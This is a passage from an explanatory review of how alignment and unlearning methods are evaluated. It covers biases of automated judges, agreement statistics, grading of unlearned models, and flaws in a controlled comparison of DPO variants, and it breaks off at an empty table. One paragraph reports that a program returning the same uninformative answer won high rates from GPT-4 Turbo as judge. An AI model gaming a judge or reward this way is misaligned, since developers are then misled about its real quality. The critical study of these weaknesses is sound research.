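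Longer answers look more thorough, so a judge may favor them even when the extra text adds nothing. Hou and colleagues compared automated judges with human voters on the same pairs of answers, using a regression to separate the effect of length from those of content and citations. Length had no clear effect on people's votes. The verdicts of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 strongly favored longer answers, while length had little effect on those of Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four judges trained specifically for judging. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt to counter the bias, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same, so asking a judge to ignore length seems to do little.

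AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate removes the effect afterwards. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and then calculates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

where d is the difference in length, b is the judge's taste for length, and a is everything else. If a = 0, b = 0.8 and d = 1, the raw win rate is 69% and the controlled one is 50%. The correction can change a ranking, as it did in Pang and colleagues' comparison of Selective DPO with ordinary DPO. The regression can't tell padding from useful detail, though, so a method that teaches a model to give more complete answers loses some of the credit it deserves.

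### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting can sway a judge in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made 200 pairs of answers for each formatting pattern, such as bold text, by taking answers that contained the pattern and making otherwise identical copies without it. The table shows how often two judges preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. An unbiased judge would score 50%. ArmoRM is the reward model that Gao and colleagues used as one of their judges.

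| Pattern | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| List | 75.8% | 50.5% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 34.5% |
| Link | 87.3% | 27.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 28.5% |

Both judges favored responses with bold text, but GPT-4 Turbo favored links and ArmoRM penalized them. If one alignment method makes a model add links and another doesn't, the choice between these judges could determine which method scores higher.

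People share some of GPT-4's preferences for formatting. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two sets contain different answers, so the figures don't measure exactly how much stronger GPT-4's preference for bold text is. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, but people did not.

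A reward model can learn a bias towards a format such as lists from very little data and then pass it on to the aligned model. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists to a reward model's training data, equal to 0.7% of the baseline set, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Removing biases one at a time risks strengthening others. After developers retrained one reward model to remove several other biases, it preferred lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5%. Asking for separate scores on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness may work better, since GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels this way and they showed less format bias.

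In an extreme case of gaming a judge, researchers obtained high win rates from GPT-4 Turbo with a program that returned the same uninformative answer to every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so these win rates may not hold for current judges.

### A judge that taught the model

Judges also tend to favour their own answers, probably because the features a model prefers when grading resemble those it produces when writing. This bias matters in alignment even when the judge's own answers aren't being compared. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Preference Leakage* that a model trained on another model's text can inherit enough of its style to benefit from the same bias. They call this preference leakage and distinguish three relationships between the model that wrote the training data and the judge: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same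 family.

Their main experiment covers the first relationship. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, which gave three "students" of each model. They then compared the students in pairs and had all three teachers judge every comparison. With w_ij for the win rate of teacher i's student when teacher j is the judge, the preference leakage score is

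$$PLS = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right),\qquad a_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
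| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the two students are equally good on average, a score of 28.7% means that each judge picks its own student about 64% of the time, so the choice of judge decides which student wins.

Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini, and the score doesn't show which of the two judges is biased. Suppose GPT-4o were impartial and gave its own student 50%, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 30%. The score would still be about 21%. The results could reflect a strong bias in one judge and little in the other two, or preferences so similar in GPT-4o and Llama that their biases cancel.

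The leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model. It was also larger for smaller students, perhaps because a small model learns repeated features such as format more easily than it learns content. Choosing a judge unrelated to the training data would help, but developers often don't disclose what they trained on. Models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval are exposed to this leakage, because GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers and wrote some of them, and versions of GPT-4 also judge AlpacaEval. Much of the advantage should cancel when two methods use the same data, but it won't when one uses GPT-4's answers and the other uses answers from the model being trained.

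### The question put to the judge

A judge without any of these biases would still have to know what "better" means. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, asked about several qualities separately. They started from one fine-tuned LLaMA 7B model and aligned it in different ways:

- DPO.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF.
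- KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning.
- Best-of-16, which leaves the model unchanged, samples 16 answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The table gives the percentages for sampled answers. The factuality and conciseness scores use AlpacaEval's prompts. The safety score combines how often a model needlessly refuses neutral prompts with two measures of how it handles a separate set of 700 harmful prompts.

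| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 66.9% | 31.9% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 66.2% | 25.6% | 91.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 62.6% | 33.5% | 68.9% |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 44.1% | 71.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.5% | 48.7% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 56.1% | 86.2% |

The ranking on conciseness is the reverse of the ranking on factuality, except that KTO and DPO are swapped. KTO's 8-point lead over PPO on factuality is probably too large to be due to chance, and PPO's lead on conciseness is three times as large. Asking only which answer is better mixes these qualities in unknown proportions. If the verdict were a weighted average of factuality and conciseness, KTO would beat PPO only if factuality had more than about 75% of the weight.

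Part of the conflict may come from the study's definitions, since factuality includes completeness, which favours long answers, while conciseness penalises them. The results also depend on the prompts. On 1,033 prompts more like the training data, PPO scored one point higher than DPO on factuality instead of 7 points lower. For the harmful prompts, the reference answers were written by the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then reviewed and corrected by people. The judge was therefore comparing each method with largely its own text, so any self-preference would lower all the safety scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

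### What agreement with people proves

Researchers use automated judges despite these problems because human grading has serious problems too. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that human grading is slow and expensive and that graders disagree, which makes their results hard to reproduce when a developer has to test a model continuously. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about $4,000, or 4 cents each, which is less than it would cost to have a person read two long answers.

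Automated judges often agree closely with people. Janiak and colleagues checked their judge against experts on 1,920 answers and found 98.4% agreement on safety and 84.8% on whether a refusal offered a constructive alternative. Arena-Hard's ranking of models correlates at 96.7% with the ranking from human votes on hard prompts in Chatbot Arena.

Disagreement among people also limits how often a judge can agree with them. If each person matches the consensus 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two people would agree with each other 82% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them only 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with one person 85% of the time would match the consensus about 94% of the time, more often than either person does.

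But the same percentage can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. If people and the judge each call 95% of answers equivalent to the reference, they will agree on at least 90% of the answers even if their verdicts are unrelated.

A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of g can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − g in either direction. In the worst case, the judge therefore ranks two models reliably only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − g), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement and 2 points at 99%.

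Dorner and colleagues also describe a case where the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, for a true score of 90%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for 95%. On the 20 questions where the key is wrong, a model scores a point only if it makes the same mistake as the judge. A does so 10 times and B 5 times, so A scores 90% and B 85%. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU. Although 79% of the key was correct, the ranking changed a great deal, but it didn't fully reverse.

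This is consistent with Arena-Hard's 96.7%. A judge can correctly rank models of very different strength and still put the best few in the wrong order, and comparisons of alignment methods usually concern small differences between similar models.

### Consistent and wrong

Running a judge several times tests the reliability of its scores but not their validity, although some researchers take similar verdicts as a sign of quality. If a judge always adds ten points for bold text, averaging many runs will not remove those points.

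*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and reliability separately. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people and two judge models that can run on a personal computer scored every answer from 0 to 100. The judge models scored each answer three times.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average score above people's |
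|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

Disagreement among the people can't explain the low correlations, since the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. An excess of 23 points wouldn't change a ranking if it were the same for every answer, but the weak correlations show that it varied. The judges were old, small models grading an even weaker one. If most of its answers were poor, the scores may have covered a narrow range, which would lower the correlation. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a frontier model, but the distinction between a constant excess and one that varies still applies.

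Larger panels of judges don't fully solve the problem either, because judges can have trouble with the same cases. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had also rated. They estimated each summary's quality separately from the models' and the people's ratings, adjusting for strict and lenient raters. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.37, and it rose to 0.69 when they used only the seven largest models and the three human experts.

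The researchers then classed cases as hard if the ratings were far from what their statistical model predicted. People and models had trouble with different cases. On consistency (whether the source supports the summary's claims), 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Summaries copied from the source were hard more often for the models than for people, while reworded ones showed little difference. Judges don't necessarily get hard cases wrong. But if errors are also more common in certain kinds of text, the judge will have different error rates for two methods that lead a model to write differently, and this can produce a false ranking.

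### How many human labels can a judge save?

Since a judge needs human labels to correct it, the practical benefit is the number of labels it saves. The correction described earlier uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Dorner and colleagues study a more efficient approach that also uses them as direct measurements. It takes the average of the judge's verdicts on a large sample, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled part, and combines the result with the plain average of the human labels. With the best weights, this is never less precise than the human labels alone. If the judge can grade unlimited answers, it multiplies the value of each label by

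$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3. For the judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.95 and a true rate of 5%, ρ is about 0.64 and the factor about 1.7. The 200 labels in the earlier example would do the work of about 340, and the margin would shrink from ±3.0 to ±2.3 points.

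The method requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those under test. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues show that this kind of estimate becomes biased when people labelled an older set of answers with a different true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that τ can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, so no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels, however many answers the judge grades. Yes/no questions show why. When the judge and the model disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, at least half of the answers it marks as wrong are right, so a "wrong" mark from the judge carries little information.

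In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. They exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit applies most directly when a new model may be better than every available judge, and less when the judge has an advantage over the tested model, such as a reference answer.

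## How well do automated judges grade unlearning?

Grading unlearning is easier for a judge than comparing two free-form answers, because the judge usually gets the reference answer along with the reply. If the question is who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials, the judge only has to decide whether the reply names Bridget Bishop. But unlearned models also refuse, produce gibberish and give half-right answers, and it isn't always obvious how to grade these.

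### Why researchers moved away from word overlap

ROUGE-L ignores meaning, as Singh and colleagues illustrate with the reference answer "The capital of France is Paris."

| Reply | ROUGE-L recall | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | Yes |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | Yes |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | No |

Part of the spread comes from the scoring program, which apparently treats "Of" and "of" as different words, and also "France," and "France". If it ignored capitalization and punctuation, the two correct replies would score 0.67 and 0.50, while the wrong one would still score 0.83.

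*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes a worse failure in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. R-TOFU, a version of TOFU for such models, grades forgetting partly by how little the new reasoning resembles the original. One model wrote a full stop 1,000 times after unlearning with R²MU, which pushes activations towards random vectors as RMU does. This counts as excellent forgetting because it resembles nothing in the original. A model that restates the question and then refuses gets a lower score, because the original reasoning opened with the same restatement. Maccoby and Wang therefore kept only the judge's part of the score. Their objection is sound, although the change helps their own method, REDaCT, which produces this kind of refusal.

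Combining word overlap with a second measure can also hide a leak. Bushipaka and colleagues define forget quality (a different score from TOFU's) as 1 minus the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L recall and the probability of the reference answer. If a reply contains the whole reference answer but the model gives that exact wording a probability of only 0.01, the harmonic mean is about 0.02 and forget quality is still about 0.98.

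The paper that introduces GRACE, a method of selecting training data, concludes that it forgets as well as its rivals. For each unlearning method, the three ways of selecting data differed by at most 0.012 in forget quality, which is an overlap score. But when a judge scored each reply for leakage, GRACE had the worst average rank, 1.87 on a scale where 3 is best, compared with 2.16 for selection by text similarity. The overlap score may not capture this difference.

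### What six people checked

For their own tests, Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which uses the question and the reference answer to grade each reply as correct or incorrect. Six people checked its verdicts on 360 replies to LPF forget questions. They were shown each verdict along with the question, reference answer and reply.

All six people agreed on 96.7% of the replies, and pairs of them agreed on 97.8% on average. These percentages measure agreement among the people, not the judge's accuracy. Singh and colleagues report the judge's agreement with people separately and call it high. They also compared the ROUGE-L and judge scores with the human labels and found that ROUGE-L separated right replies from wrong ones poorly, while the judge did so almost perfectly.

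However, the human labelers could see the judge's verdicts. They may have accepted those verdicts in doubtful cases, which would make the judge look better, including in the comparison with ROUGE-L. It would have been safer to collect the human labels before revealing the verdicts.

Most of the replies were probably also easy to grade. They came from all the methods in the main LPF comparison, and most of those models had forgotten nearly everything. The nine models, including the original, have an average worst-case accuracy of 18%. If the sample had equal numbers of replies from each, at most about 18% of the replies contained the right fact, and a judge that always answered "no" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

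### Did the judge change the ranking?

Singh and colleagues report that switching from ROUGE to the judge changes how methods rank on RWKU, but they changed the question wording at the same time. The judge's single-question scores can separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows the ROUGE and judge scores in per cent for one wording of each question, where lower scores mean more forgetting.

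| Method | Fill-in-the-blank, ROUGE | Fill-in-the-blank, judge | Direct questions, ROUGE | Direct questions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.1 | 44.0 | 34.6 | 40.5 |
| DPO | 22.5 | 31.9 | 19.6 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 33.7 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| Gradient difference | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

On direct questions asked with a single wording, the judge gave gradient difference 0.0%, the lowest possible score. JensUn's lead over gradient difference on direct questions must therefore come from the additional wordings rather than the judge.

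The judge narrowly reverses the order of DPO and NPO on direct questions, but the worst-case scores restore the original order, so the published ranking of these two methods does not change. Replacing ROUGE with the judge raised some scores by as much as 11 points, but there is little evidence here that it changed which method is best.

### Agreement between judges

Later papers often check a judge by asking another model to grade the same outputs. The table lists such checks alongside the human one.

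| Study | Outputs | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 360 replies to forget questions | Six people who saw the judge's verdict | All six people agreed on 96.7% |
| Singh and colleagues | All LPF forget replies of three models | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash | Worst-case accuracy differed by at most 1 point |
| Maccoby and Wang | 100 answers to forget questions, from six methods | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o | 94% agreement, κ = 0.91 |
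| Maccoby and Wang | The reasoning before those answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o | Rank correlation 0.96 |
| Bushipaka and colleagues | A subset of replies to forget questions | DeepSeek V4-Flash, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 | α = 0.66 for leakage, 0.45 for deviation quality, 0.73 for coherence |
| Bushipaka and colleagues | A subset of replies to other test questions | The same three models | α = 0.86 to 0.91 |

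Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share p_o of cases and would agree on p_e by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Agreement of 94% and a κ of 0.907 imply that the graders would have agreed on about 35% of the answers by chance. Krippendorff's α (alpha) also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of graders and with numerical scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff recommends an α of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so even the leakage score falls just short.

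None of these numbers shows that the judges are right, because two judges can make the same mistake. For example, both might accept a wrong date because it is close to the right one. Shared mistakes are more likely between the two Gemini models because they come from the same developer. The comparison of Claude with GPT-4o is more useful because it can help reveal bias from Claude's role in building REDaCT, the method under test. REDaCT doesn't change the model's parameters. A detector checks the reasoning sentence by sentence, and when it finds a leak, REDaCT cuts the text there and steers the model towards a refusal. Claude provided the labels used to train the detector and GPT-4o did not, so Claude might be unusually lenient with text the detector lets through.

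A high rate of agreement can also come mostly from easy cases. Maccoby and Wang drew their 100 answers evenly from six methods. On that forget set, one method always refused and another produced broken text 99% of the time. These two account for about 33 answers. The other four methods leaked the fact in 77% to 90% of their answers, so only 11 or 12 of their answers avoided a leak. If all six disagreements fell among these, the two judges agreed on only about half of them. The disagreements may have been spread more evenly, but the overall agreement rate doesn't show where they fell.

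Bushipaka and colleagues report agreement separately for each quality, and it is much higher for ordinary test questions than for forget questions. The judges' scores for leakage may still have been close. If nearly every reply leaks nothing, the scores are bunched together and a few disagreements lower α sharply.

The deviation quality score rewards a reply for departing from the original answer. In the disputed cases, the judges disagreed about meaningless repetition. Some scored it high because it reveals nothing, while others scored it low because they didn't consider it a valid way of departing from the answer. The judges understood the text well enough, but the instructions didn't specify what counts as good forgetting.

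### Refusals, gibberish and half-right answers

Singh and colleagues give their judge detailed rules, as do Maccoby and Wang, but the two sets conflict. The table applies both sets to invented replies to the question about the first person executed at Salem, Bridget Bishop. The table's grades come from reading the rules, not from running a model.

| Reply | Singh and colleagues' rules | Maccoby and Wang's rules |
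|---|---|---|
| "Bishop." | Known | Leak |
| "Bridget." | Forgotten | Leak |
| "Nobody was executed, but Bishop was the first." | Known | Leak |
| "Sarah Good." | Forgotten | Hallucination |
| "I have no idea." | Forgotten | Refusal |
| "the the the the" | Forgotten | Collapse |
| "The woman hanged on 10 June 1692." | Forgotten | Unclear |

An automated judge can usually recognise a refusal easily, but it can establish only that the reply doesn't contain the fact, not that the model has lost it. Refusals are harder to grade when the reference answer itself says that no information is available, as some in TOFU do, because a refusal then matches the reference answer. Maccoby and Wang instruct their judge to count such a reply as a refusal rather than a leak.

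A yes-or-no judge that checks only whether an answer reveals the unlearned fact gives gibberish and a polite refusal the same grade. Maccoby and Wang's four labels distinguish them. Both REDaCT and R²MU kept the fact out of every final answer, so they would tie on leak rate alone, but REDaCT's answers were all coherent refusals, while 95% to 100% of R²MU's were broken text.

When an answer is partly correct, someone has to decide how much of it must match the reference answer to count. Singh and colleagues require all the important information, which for a person means the surname. Maccoby and Wang count any part of a name or date. Their rule suits a privacy request, where even half an address is too much to reveal, but it also counts more lucky guesses, since a model that invents a date will sometimes get the month right. Forget accuracy can't be compared between studies that use different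 rules.

Some unlearning methods often produce plausible false answers. On the two larger forget sets, Maccoby and Wang found invented facts in more than 92% of the answers that didn't leak after gradient ascent, gradient difference or gradient ascent with a KL penalty. A judge with the reference answer can easily tell Sarah Good from Bridget Bishop, but near misses are harder to grade. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds. Singh and colleagues allow rounding if it "preserves the necessary precision", so a judge could reasonably accept or reject "about 75 seconds". Even when the verdict is clear, telling whether a near miss is a remnant of knowledge or a good guess requires a comparison with a retain model.

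A single reference answer helps a judge least when a reply hints at the answer without stating it. The last reply in the table doesn't name Bridget Bishop, but anyone who looks up the date can identify her. A judge model trained on that history may detect the hint. It can't detect hints about TOFU's invented authors unless it is given the other facts about them. Maccoby and Wang therefore gave Claude every known fact about the author when they used it to label leaks for their detector. They also ran Claude twice on each chain of thought and resolved disagreements by hand.

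In the main tests, the judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 for how much it repeats or hints at the fact. Such scores are less exact than labels. Claude's and GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.077 on average, while the scores for REDaCT and R²MU were only 0.016 apart on the largest forget set. If one judge usually gives one of the methods higher scores than the other judge does, the choice of judge could decide which method ranks higher.

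### How a 1% error becomes 26%

Worst-case scoring makes some judge errors much more serious, because one "yes" among all the replies is enough to count a fact as known. If the judge wrongly accepts a share f of wrong replies, and its errors on k replies are independent, the formula for repeated sampling also gives the chance that it flags a forgotten fact:

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Singh and colleagues grade 30 replies per fact on LPF.

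| Wrong replies accepted | 1 reply per fact | 10 replies | 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 18.3% | 45.5% |

A judge that is right about 99% of wrong replies would thus count about a quarter of the forgotten facts as still known. But errors are rarely independent, since a model may give the same nearly correct answer to every paraphrase and the judge may accept it every time. If all the errors concerned the same 1% of facts, the score would be only one percentage point too high. The true effect lies between these extremes.

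The opposite error, marking a correct reply as wrong, does much less harm. A judge that misses one correct reply in ten will almost certainly still catch a fact that the model reveals in most of its 30 replies, though it will miss about a tenth of the facts that appear in only one reply.

The scores Singh and colleagues report rule out a 1% error rate for the judge on at least some kinds of reply. JensUn has a worst-case accuracy of 0% on 100 facts, so the judge accepted none of about 3,000 replies as correct. If errors are independent, its error rate on such replies is very likely below 0.1%. Gradient ascent also scored 0%, and gradient difference scored 2%. But a judge could hardly mistake JensUn's "No idea" or gradient ascent's gibberish for a date or a name, so these results are weak evidence of its error rate on fluent false answers.

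A very small error rate could matter for methods with higher scores. RMU's worst-case accuracy on LPF is 12%, but a judge that wrongly accepted 0.43% of replies would produce the same figure even if the model had forgotten everything. For DPO, which scores 32%, the judge's error rate would have to be 1.3%. Changing the judge from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 raised RMU's score only from 12% to 13%. This is some evidence against large errors, because an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher in the second judge would have added about five points. However, the comparison can't detect errors that both judges make.

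These errors could also favour one type of method. A method that teaches a model to refuse gives the judge almost no chance to accept a wrong reply, while a method that leaves the model inventing names gives the judge 30 chances per fact. Two methods that had removed the same knowledge could then get quite different scores. Checking for this would take little work, because only a "yes" from the judge can raise a worst-case score. Someone would only have to read the accepted replies, which cover 12 facts for RMU and 32 for DPO.

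## What can a controlled study establish about these methods?

A controlled study changes one factor, such as the training loss, while the model, the data and the test stay the same. If the score then changes, either that factor or chance is responsible. To find out how much chance can do, researchers repeat every condition with several seeds and compare the difference between methods with the spread between runs. Welch's t-test divides the difference in average scores by its standard error:

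$$t=\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here m is a method's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores across runs, and n is the number of runs. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is about 1.3 points, so a lead of 1 point could easily be due to chance.

### About 240 runs on school mathematics

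*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, applied this design to alignment methods. Li wrote one training program for all of them, so that only the loss would differ, and ran it about 240 times on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from models' own answers to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main score was the share of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems answered correctly.

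The table lists most of the methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
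| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

Li draws three main conclusions. First, rankings depend on model size. SimPO came last in this table at 1.5B and first at 7B. Second, changing DPO's loss yields almost no improvement. In a separate comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of the other losses did significantly better than the original. Third, the choice of method matters mainly on the training task. At 1.5B, five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

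The study controlled less than its design suggests. Supervised fine-tuning used GSM8K's own worked solutions, while DPO and related methods used pairs of model-written answers, so comparing them varies both the data and the loss. Li also tested the 0.5B model without worked examples in the prompt, but gave the 1.5B and 7B models eight examples.

### Identical settings may not be fair settings

Li trained every method with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the preference methods with β = 0.1. That looks even-handed, but β does different work in different losses. SimPO's loss is

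$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin. The method compares average log probabilities per token, which are much smaller numbers than DPO's sums over whole answers, so it needs a larger β. In *SimPO* (2024), the researchers who introduced the method used a β of 2.0 or 2.5. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 to 1.5. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the search ranges run from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3.0 for SimPO. Li's value of 0.1 is ordinary for DPO and at most a third of any of these values for SimPO.

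The margin shows how much this matters. The expression in brackets reaches zero when the chosen answer's average log probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β. With Li's γ of 0.5, the required difference is 5, so the chosen answer's tokens must be about 148 times as probable on average as the rejected answer's. The settings in *SimPO* give differences between 0.12 and 0.8, so the chosen answer's tokens need to be only 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable.

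With a small β, the method also trains almost as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly as on those it has yet to separate. As in DPO, each pair has a weight that shrinks as the model separates its two answers. With β = 2 and γ = 1, one of the settings in *SimPO*, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as the difference per token grows from 0 to 1. With Li's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. A mathematical analysis in *ξ-DPO* (2026) also traces SimPO's sensitivity to β to the way it filters out well-separated pairs.

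Li writes that the 20 variants ran with their published default settings. But SimPO scored 38.2% in that comparison and 38.7% in the main one, where the listed β is 0.1, so it probably had the same settings in both. SimPO's significant deficit of 11.5 points therefore applies to SimPO with an unusual β. The settings can't fully explain the deficit, since SimPO came first at 7B with the same settings.

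### A gain of four points that did not count

Li ran each of the 20 variants five times on the 1.5B model and compared the other 19 with DPO. If all 19 were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would differ significantly from DPO at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction limits these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0026.

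ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), and DPOP, a variant of DPO, beat DPO by 3.9 points (p = 0.019). Both results fail the corrected threshold, but Li's description of the gains as noise is stronger than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead is about 1 to 7 points taken alone and about −2 to +10 points when corrected for all 19 tests, so these runs are compatible with both a large gain and no gain.

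Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, but DPO's five runs varied too much for that, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If both methods vary that much, by the standard calculation a gain must be at least 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection at the ordinary threshold, and about 8 points at the corrected one. A true gain of 4 points would pass the corrected test less than one time in five.

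Li's other runs suggest that such a gain was missed. In the comparison of 20 variants, IPO led DPO by 2.6 points (p = 0.06). When Li later trained both methods three more times for the main comparison, every IPO run beat every DPO run, with IPO scoring between 52.0% and 52.5% and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. The two experiments may share some seeds, so the second may not be a fully independent confirmation. Still, a lead of about 3 points fits poorly with Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point.

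### Repeated runs that were copies

In the first version of Li's main comparison, changing the seed did not affect the scores of methods trained on fixed data, except for IPO's at 0.5B. Li's program shuffled the training data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 unless the program sets another, and Li's program didn't. Every run therefore used the same data order, and DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

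Li found the fault, published it and repeated the 1.5B runs with a proper shuffle. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but their scores changed. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. A fixed data order had made SimPO look almost 5 points better than it was on average. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

Li did not repeat the 7B runs. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for several of those scores, but this is a result of the fault and does not measure precision. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points at 7B, which is less than the gap between those two DPO runs at 3B. Its 9.4-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is harder to attribute to the shuffle.

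The fault also casts some doubt on the significance tests. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy differs between seeds. Identical training followed by greedy decoding should give identical accuracy, so it is unclear what caused the variation that the p-values depend on.

### Getting it right or writing it right

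A program has to extract the final number from each reply before checking the answer. Strict extraction accepts the number only in a prescribed format, while lenient extraction also accepts it in other formats. The original 3B model scored 10.7% with strict extraction and 62.9% with lenient extraction, so it could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answer in the required format.

The 3B figures below come from the runs before Li corrected the shuffle, so they differ slightly from those in the first table.

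| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
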